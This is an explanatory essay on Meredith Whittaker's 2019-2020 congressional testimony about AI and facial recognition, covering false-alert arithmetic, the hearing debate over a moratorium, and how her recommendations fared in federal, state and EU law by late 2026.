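The share of alerts that are wrong can be much higher than the share of people wrongly flagged. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and 5 of them are on a watchlist. The system finds 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the others, or about 10 people. Police then have 14 alerts, and 10 of them, or 71 percent, are wrong, although the system wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the crowd. If only one person on the watchlist had walked past, and the system had caught them, 10 of the 11 alerts would have been wrong.

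An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the first percentage, and at 96 percent an alert is very poor grounds for a stop. A passerby wondering how likely they are to be flagged needs the second. Whittaker called the figure an "error rate" without saying what it measured, which made it easy to confuse the two. In the next sentence she cited a "100%" error rate from a New York trial, but that figure measured a different kind of error: the system had failed to identify any drivers.

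### The case against a halt

Three of the other witnesses offered alternatives to a halt. Castro, the think-tank witness, called bans and moratoriums "misguided" and gave examples of uses they would stop. A Colorado hospital used facial recognition to make sure that cancer patients got the right treatment, and airlines had used it to board 350 passengers in under 20 minutes, half the usual time. Even narrow bans could have unintended effects, as San Francisco found when it accidentally barred city employees from using their iPhones.

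Parker, who represented the security industry, made a similar case for police use. He wrote in *Statement of Jake Parker* (2020) that one tool had reportedly helped identify 9,000 children and more than 10,000 traffickers in North America.

Whittaker had no good answer to this. The moratorium she proposed explicitly included health care and policing, so it could have stopped both the hospital's checks and the search for trafficked children. She neither argued that the harm outweighed these benefits nor proposed exemptions. She told Brenda Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, that the country should "pause the technology and let the rest of it catch up", where "the rest" meant independent testing, public understanding and real consent.

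Castro and Parker also thought critics had exaggerated the errors. Castro noted that some well-known findings of bias came from software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task from recognizing them. He also criticized a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. The testers had accepted matches at 80 percent confidence, while Amazon recommended 99 percent for police work.

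Parker pointed out that only 4 of the 116 one-to-one algorithms that NIST tested on mugshots had a false-positive rate above 1 percent for any group. In one example, the rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1 percent. The following month, the Security Industry Association (2020) repeated that the technology performed far better across groups than widely reported.

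These are fair corrections, but a tiny error rate matters more when a system makes many comparisons. If police searched 10,000 mugshots at the rates in Parker's example, they could expect about 1 false match at the white men's rate and 10 at the Black women's. Police can reduce both numbers by requiring closer matches, but they would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

Parker pointed to human review. He said New York detectives looking for a man who had left rice cookers in a subway station got several hundred possible matches and narrowed them down to the right one within an hour. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican and former defense lawyer, wanted to know how many people police had stopped along the way. He compared the software to a drug dog. If the dog signals and officers find nothing, they let the driver go and don't add the mistake to the dog's record.

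Later cases support Armstrong's concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A reviewer should have caught the discrepancy. Nine cases is few compared with the successes Parker listed, but it is a minimum, because suspects often don't know that police used the software.

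Whittaker's own example of a police case was less clear. She said Willie Lynch was serving eight years in Florida after a low-confidence match and had been unable to get the evidence about it for his trial. She did not say he was innocent, but by the end of the hearing the chair, Carolyn Maloney, was describing a case in which, allegedly, "a person was innocent yet put into jail".

Leong took a middle position. She wanted commercial systems to require express consent, with stricter rules where mistakes would do more harm, and she thought schools should not use facial recognition. She told the committee that the most accurate algorithms already dominated government contracts and the high end of the commercial market, so the worst results in the NIST study did not represent what most large customers used.

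On consent, Whittaker replied that people had spent twenty years clicking through notices without reading them. Those who had put photos on Flickr years earlier could not have known that IBM would use them to train facial recognition. This is a good objection to the way companies usually obtain consent. It is weaker against Leong's version, in which a hotel guest would have to enroll deliberately, but stronger again when refusing means losing access to a home or a job.

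Castro also questioned whether the public wanted a halt. In a 2018 poll by his own organization, 26 percent of Americans favored strict limits on facial recognition, and 18 percent did if the limits came at the expense of public safety. Whittaker had written that communities reject the technology once they know its risks, citing several cities that had restricted government use. Those cities show only that some communities do. But the poll measured opinion among the general public, and someone who uses facial recognition to board a plane may feel differently about a landlord installing it at the front door.

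### Meadows and Jordan

Mark Meadows came closest to Whittaker's first point when he explained why the committee should not dwell on false positives. He gave the example of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28 members in the mugshot test. Meadows feared that "they will properly identify Mr. Gomez and use it in the wrong manner". Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, also warned his own party against objecting only to errors, and asked what it would say once the technology was 95 percent accurate.

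The later arrests show that Meadows was far too optimistic about how soon engineers would eliminate errors, but his argument doesn't depend on that prediction. Closing the hearing, Gomez said that errors still mattered to the person who went to jail or lost a job because of one.

Jordan wanted limits on government but not on private companies, because he feared that officials could track people at a protest or political rally. He asked Whittaker whether she wanted a "flat-out moratorium" on government use, and she said yes. When he asked whether she also meant the private sector, she said both and gave the Baltimore example.

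Jordan's proposal at the end was narrower. Federal agencies would first tell Congress how they used facial recognition and would not expand that use in the meantime. They could keep the systems they already had, and the plan would not have applied to a landlord in Brooklyn.

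## What lawmakers did with her recommendations

By late 2026 Congress had not enacted any of Whittaker's main recommendations as she proposed them. Parts of several had become law elsewhere, mostly in US states and the European Union, often for reasons that had little to do with her.

### Questions from the science committee

Five Republicans questioned the panel in June 2019. Three of them, Jim Baird, Brian Babin and Jenniffer González-Colón, questioned only witnesses other than Whittaker, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript. Babin asked Clark and Tourassi what it would mean if another country came to dominate AI.

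Roger Marshall asked how to get developers to build in safety features whose benefits users might not notice. Clark suggested competitions to produce the least biased system. Whittaker wanted to make companies liable for any harm, with their most powerful people bearing the most responsibility. This was arguably stronger than any of her four formal recommendations, but Marshall moved on to the next witness. Anthony Gonzalez asked about deepfakes. Whittaker blamed the algorithms that promote sensational content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and Gonzalez said, "I completely agree."

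The Democrats asked her more questions, though many of them were also thinking about research and education. *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI* (Anderson, 2019) reported wide agreement on interdisciplinary research, more resources for researchers and continued American dominance, none of which required companies to do anything.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, counted 24 concrete recommendations from the four witnesses and hoped the committee would follow up on many of them. He then asked what he called "the Skynet question", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and wondered whether AI might become conscious. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared humanity to the Neanderthals and asked how much research went into preventing "self-awareness and ambition" in machines. In this exchange, Whittaker only questioned the Turing test, which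 Sherman had raised as a measure of machine intelligence.

These questions took time away from her subject, but they look less eccentric now. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate over whether to slow the most advanced AI dominated US technology policy that month.

Haley Stevens closed the questioning by pointing to a resolution she had introduced earlier that year with Brenda Lawrence and Ro Khanna. It supported guidelines for the ethical development of AI but would not have been binding. She called it "a step in that direction".

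### The AI strategy bill

The bipartisan bill that Baird promised that day became law on 1 January 2021. Johnson introduced it in March 2020 as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, and Congress passed it as part of the annual defense bill. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, authorized research institutes through the National Science Foundation and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

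The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 contains none of Whittaker's four proposals. It does not require companies to assess their systems, disclose them or open them to auditors, and it gives no new protection to employees who object to a project. The provision closest to her concerns is an advisory subcommittee on law enforcement, whose tasks include advising the president on whether government use of facial recognition needs more oversight or limits.

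Clark had more success than Whittaker because he had asked for a larger role for NIST and more money for research, both of which the committee could deliver. The bill's main idea also predated the hearing. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, told the panel that he had already introduced a bill to expand AI research and that three senators had introduced a companion bill.

A less prominent law, the AI in Government Act, had more effect on impact assessments. Jerry McNerney, who had doubted that companies could give up their trade secrets, had introduced it in May 2019. It became law in December 2020 and required the White House budget office to tell federal agencies how to govern their use of AI. The office's 2024 instructions, issued partly under that act, required agencies to assess AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The 2025 replacement kept the requirement for "high-impact"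 uses. But agencies assess their own systems, and their senior AI officials can waive the requirement.

### The bill Maloney promised

Carolyn Maloney's House Committee on Oversight and Reform never marked up the facial recognition bill she promised in January 2020. *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2020), the official account of its work in that two-year Congress, lists the bills the committee considered at business meetings, and none is about facial recognition. The passage on the technology mentions only the three hearings and a request for a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Elsewhere, the document mentions Maloney's bills on acting officials and childhood trauma but none on facial recognition, so she probably never introduced one.

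The pandemic may not be the whole explanation. House offices began working remotely that March, but the committee held two business meetings between the hearing and the shutdown. At one of them, on 4 March, it approved a bill for a study of minor league baseball's contribution to American life and culture.

Disagreement over private companies was probably a bigger obstacle. Defense Daily reported that Democrats were preparing a "comprehensive" bill. Jim Jordan wanted to start with the federal government, and a year of talks between the two parties' staffs had not produced a shared text. Two of the Republicans most interested in the subject then left their posts. Mark Meadows left Congress to become President Trump's chief of staff in March, and James Comer replaced Jordan as the committee's senior Republican in June.

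Congress got the inventory Jordan had asked for through a GAO survey that the committee had requested in November 2019. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) found that 18 of 24 agencies had used the technology in the 2020 fiscal year. The most common use, at 14 agencies, was letting staff unlock their work phones with their faces. Six agencies used it to generate leads in criminal investigations. Ten planned to expand their use by 2023, though Jordan had wanted to prevent such expansion while Congress studied the inventory.

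GAO (2021) also told a House subcommittee that 14 of 42 agencies employing law enforcement officers had used facial recognition in criminal investigations, but only one tracked which outside systems its employees used. GAO recommended that 13 agencies track this and assess the risks, but only three had acted a year later, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use increasing at US federal agencies faster than oversight*.

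### The federal moratorium bills

Other members did propose a halt. On 25 June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. The bill would have barred federal agencies from using facial recognition unless Congress specifically authorized it. Although the parties had agreed at the hearings, all 17 cosponsors were Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020). LegiScan's *US HB7356* (2020) records that the bill died in committee.

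Jayapal and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced the bill in June 2021. That version would also have withheld federal funding from state and local police who kept using the technology, according to CyberScoop's *Momentum builds on federal oversight of facial recognition tech after reported abuses*. They introduced the bill again in March 2023. Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced it in September 2026, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

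The bill is narrower than Whittaker's proposal because it does not apply to companies, so it would not have stopped the Brooklyn landlord or HireVue. It is also stricter in one respect, because its moratorium lasts until Congress votes to allow a particular use, while hers was meant to be temporary.

Smaller bills have not done much better. In 2020 and 2021, the House passed a policing bill that would have banned facial recognition in federal officers' body cameras, but the Senate did not pass it. In June 2022, Beyer, who had counted the 24 recommendations, revived that ban as a separate bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. A bill that Jayapal and three senators introduced in February 2026 would ban the technology at the two main immigration enforcement agencies and require them to delete the data, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce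 Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026).

The most telling failure may be a bipartisan bill to let air travelers prove their identity without a face scan. Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025) reported that a Senate committee dropped the bill from a planned markup in July 2025 after airlines and travel companies objected. The bill covered only government checkpoints and would still have allowed scans for passengers who liked them, while the halt Whittaker recommended would have affected far more businesses.

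### Halts by companies, cities and states

Some companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police without a law requiring it. In June 2020 IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until there was a federal law. Amazon extended its suspension in May 2021. All three companies made their announcements within about three weeks of Floyd's murder and almost five months after Whittaker testified, so the protests are a much more likely cause than the hearing. The companies' commitments were also voluntary, which was her objection to corporate ethics principles.

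Cities and states went further. By July 2021, six states and 19 cities and counties had limited facial recognition to some extent, according to CyberScoop. Most of these laws applied to police or other public bodies, but in September 2020 Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

New York State came closest to the kind of moratorium Whittaker recommended. In December 2020, it suspended the use of biometric technology in schools until officials had studied it. In September 2023, after the study, the state's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools and let local districts decide on other biometric technology.

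### Where the recommendations stood in late 2026

| Recommendation | Federal government | States, cities and the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Required for high-impact AI in federal agencies; no general law for companies | California requires risk assessments for some automated decisions |
| Waiver of trade secrecy | No general waiver | Idaho bars secrecy claims over pretrial risk tools in criminal cases |
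| Public disclosure | Agencies publish lists of their AI uses; no general rule for companies | New York City requires notice of automated hiring tools |
| Protection for whistleblowers and objectors | AI Whistleblower Protection Act introduced in 2025 | California protects some safety staff, but not objectors as such |
| Halt on facial recognition | Moratorium bill introduced four times | Local and state limits, mostly on government use |
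| Ban on affect recognition in important decisions | No general ban | EU ban in workplaces and schools, with exceptions |
| Truth in advertising | Enforced under existing consumer law | State consumer law also applies |
| Biometric privacy law on the Illinois model | Bill introduced in 2020 died | Illinois law remains, with lower potential damages |

Lawmakers have adopted impact assessments more widely than Whittaker's other recommendations, but usually without giving the public the say she wanted. Sponsors introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and again in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The bill would require companies to assess automated systems used in important decisions. California's privacy regulator now requires risk assessments from businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Businesses already using such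 systems have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessments. They write the assessments themselves and do not have to publish them.

California's rules also did little to advance her position on trade secrecy. From January 2027, the businesses must tell people before using such a system on them, but they can leave trade secrets out of the notice. The state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, similarly lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Whittaker wanted auditors to have access to company secrets, but lawmakers have mostly required new disclosures that leave them out.

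SB 53 also contains the most important new protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Since January 2026 it has barred developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

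The law would therefore not protect an engineer who reported a biased hiring tool, a contractor, or someone who refused to work on a censored search engine. It addresses dangers closer to those Beyer and Sherman asked about in 2019 than to the harms Whittaker described. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including contractors, but Lau and colleagues reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards were still stalled in Congress in September 2026.

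The EU has adopted much of what she asked for on affect recognition. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance extends the ban to job applicants. The ban does not cover software that judges only a candidate's words, which HireVue kept after dropping facial analysis. It also does not cover insurance pricing, which Whittaker had named too.

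Enforcing truth in advertising didn't require a new law, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could already act against deceptive claims. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence, much as StoneLock had in Brooklyn, that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The settlement bars the company from making such claims unless it has reliable tests to support them. That is close to what Whittaker proposed, but the FTC has to find and pursue each company separately, and a first settlement of this kind often includes no fine.

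The commission went further against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, banning it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It said the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The ban halted a private use of the technology, but it applied to only one company and came only after the harm had occurred.

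The Illinois biometric privacy law has become more expensive for companies to break since Whittaker recommended it. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. But after the state's highest court ruled that a company could owe damages for every scan, legislators amended the law in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery. The law still exempts government agencies, which she had wanted to include. Senators Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders introduced a national version in August 2020, but it also covered only private organizations, and it expired without a vote.

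### Influence and coincidence

Several of these measures were under way before Whittaker testified. Sponsors had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act eleven weeks before the 2019 hearing, where Joy Buolamwini told the science committee about it. Whittaker's testimony there cannot have inspired the bill, but AI Now may have helped to spread the idea of impact assessments, since it had published its framework for them in April 2018. Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools also came before the hearing.

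The same is true of the facial recognition halt. At a hearing in May 2019, Elijah Cummings, then chair of the oversight committee, was already asking whether Congress should impose "an all-out moratorium", according to StateScoop's *Bipartisan consensus in place for facial recognition regulation, lawmakers say*. Jordan said at the same hearing that it was "time for a timeout", according to VentureBeat's *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress*. By August, committee members were discussing a freeze on federal funding for new uses, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. House Committee in talks to restrict federal funding for facial biometrics*.

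Whittaker may still have strengthened the case. Jordan and Jimmy Gomez both cited her in support of views they already held. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform transcript, Jordan named her when he said that Congress did not know which agencies used the technology. Gomez said she had "described it correctly" when she spoke of companies hiding behind trade secrecy, because he had run into the same "brick wall".

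The committee gives her even less credit in its own account of its work. It identifies her only as the director of AI Now and says the panel testified on "racial disparities across facial recognition systems". She had mainly argued that removing those disparities would not make the technology safe.

In November 2021, FTC chair Lina Khan appointed Whittaker as a senior adviser on AI, which gave her a more direct route to influence. In August 2022 the commission asked the public whether it should limit companies' use of facial recognition, but it never adopted a rule. By September 2022 Whittaker had left to become president of Signal, the organization behind the encrypted messaging app.

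Facial recognition was a subject of her testimony, and she was in a position to advise the FTC on it. But commissioners make the agency's enforcement decisions, and the FTC was already acting on facial recognition before she arrived. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo app it accused of misleading users about the technology, and made the company delete the algorithms it had built with users' photos. The Rite Aid and IntelliVision cases came after she left.
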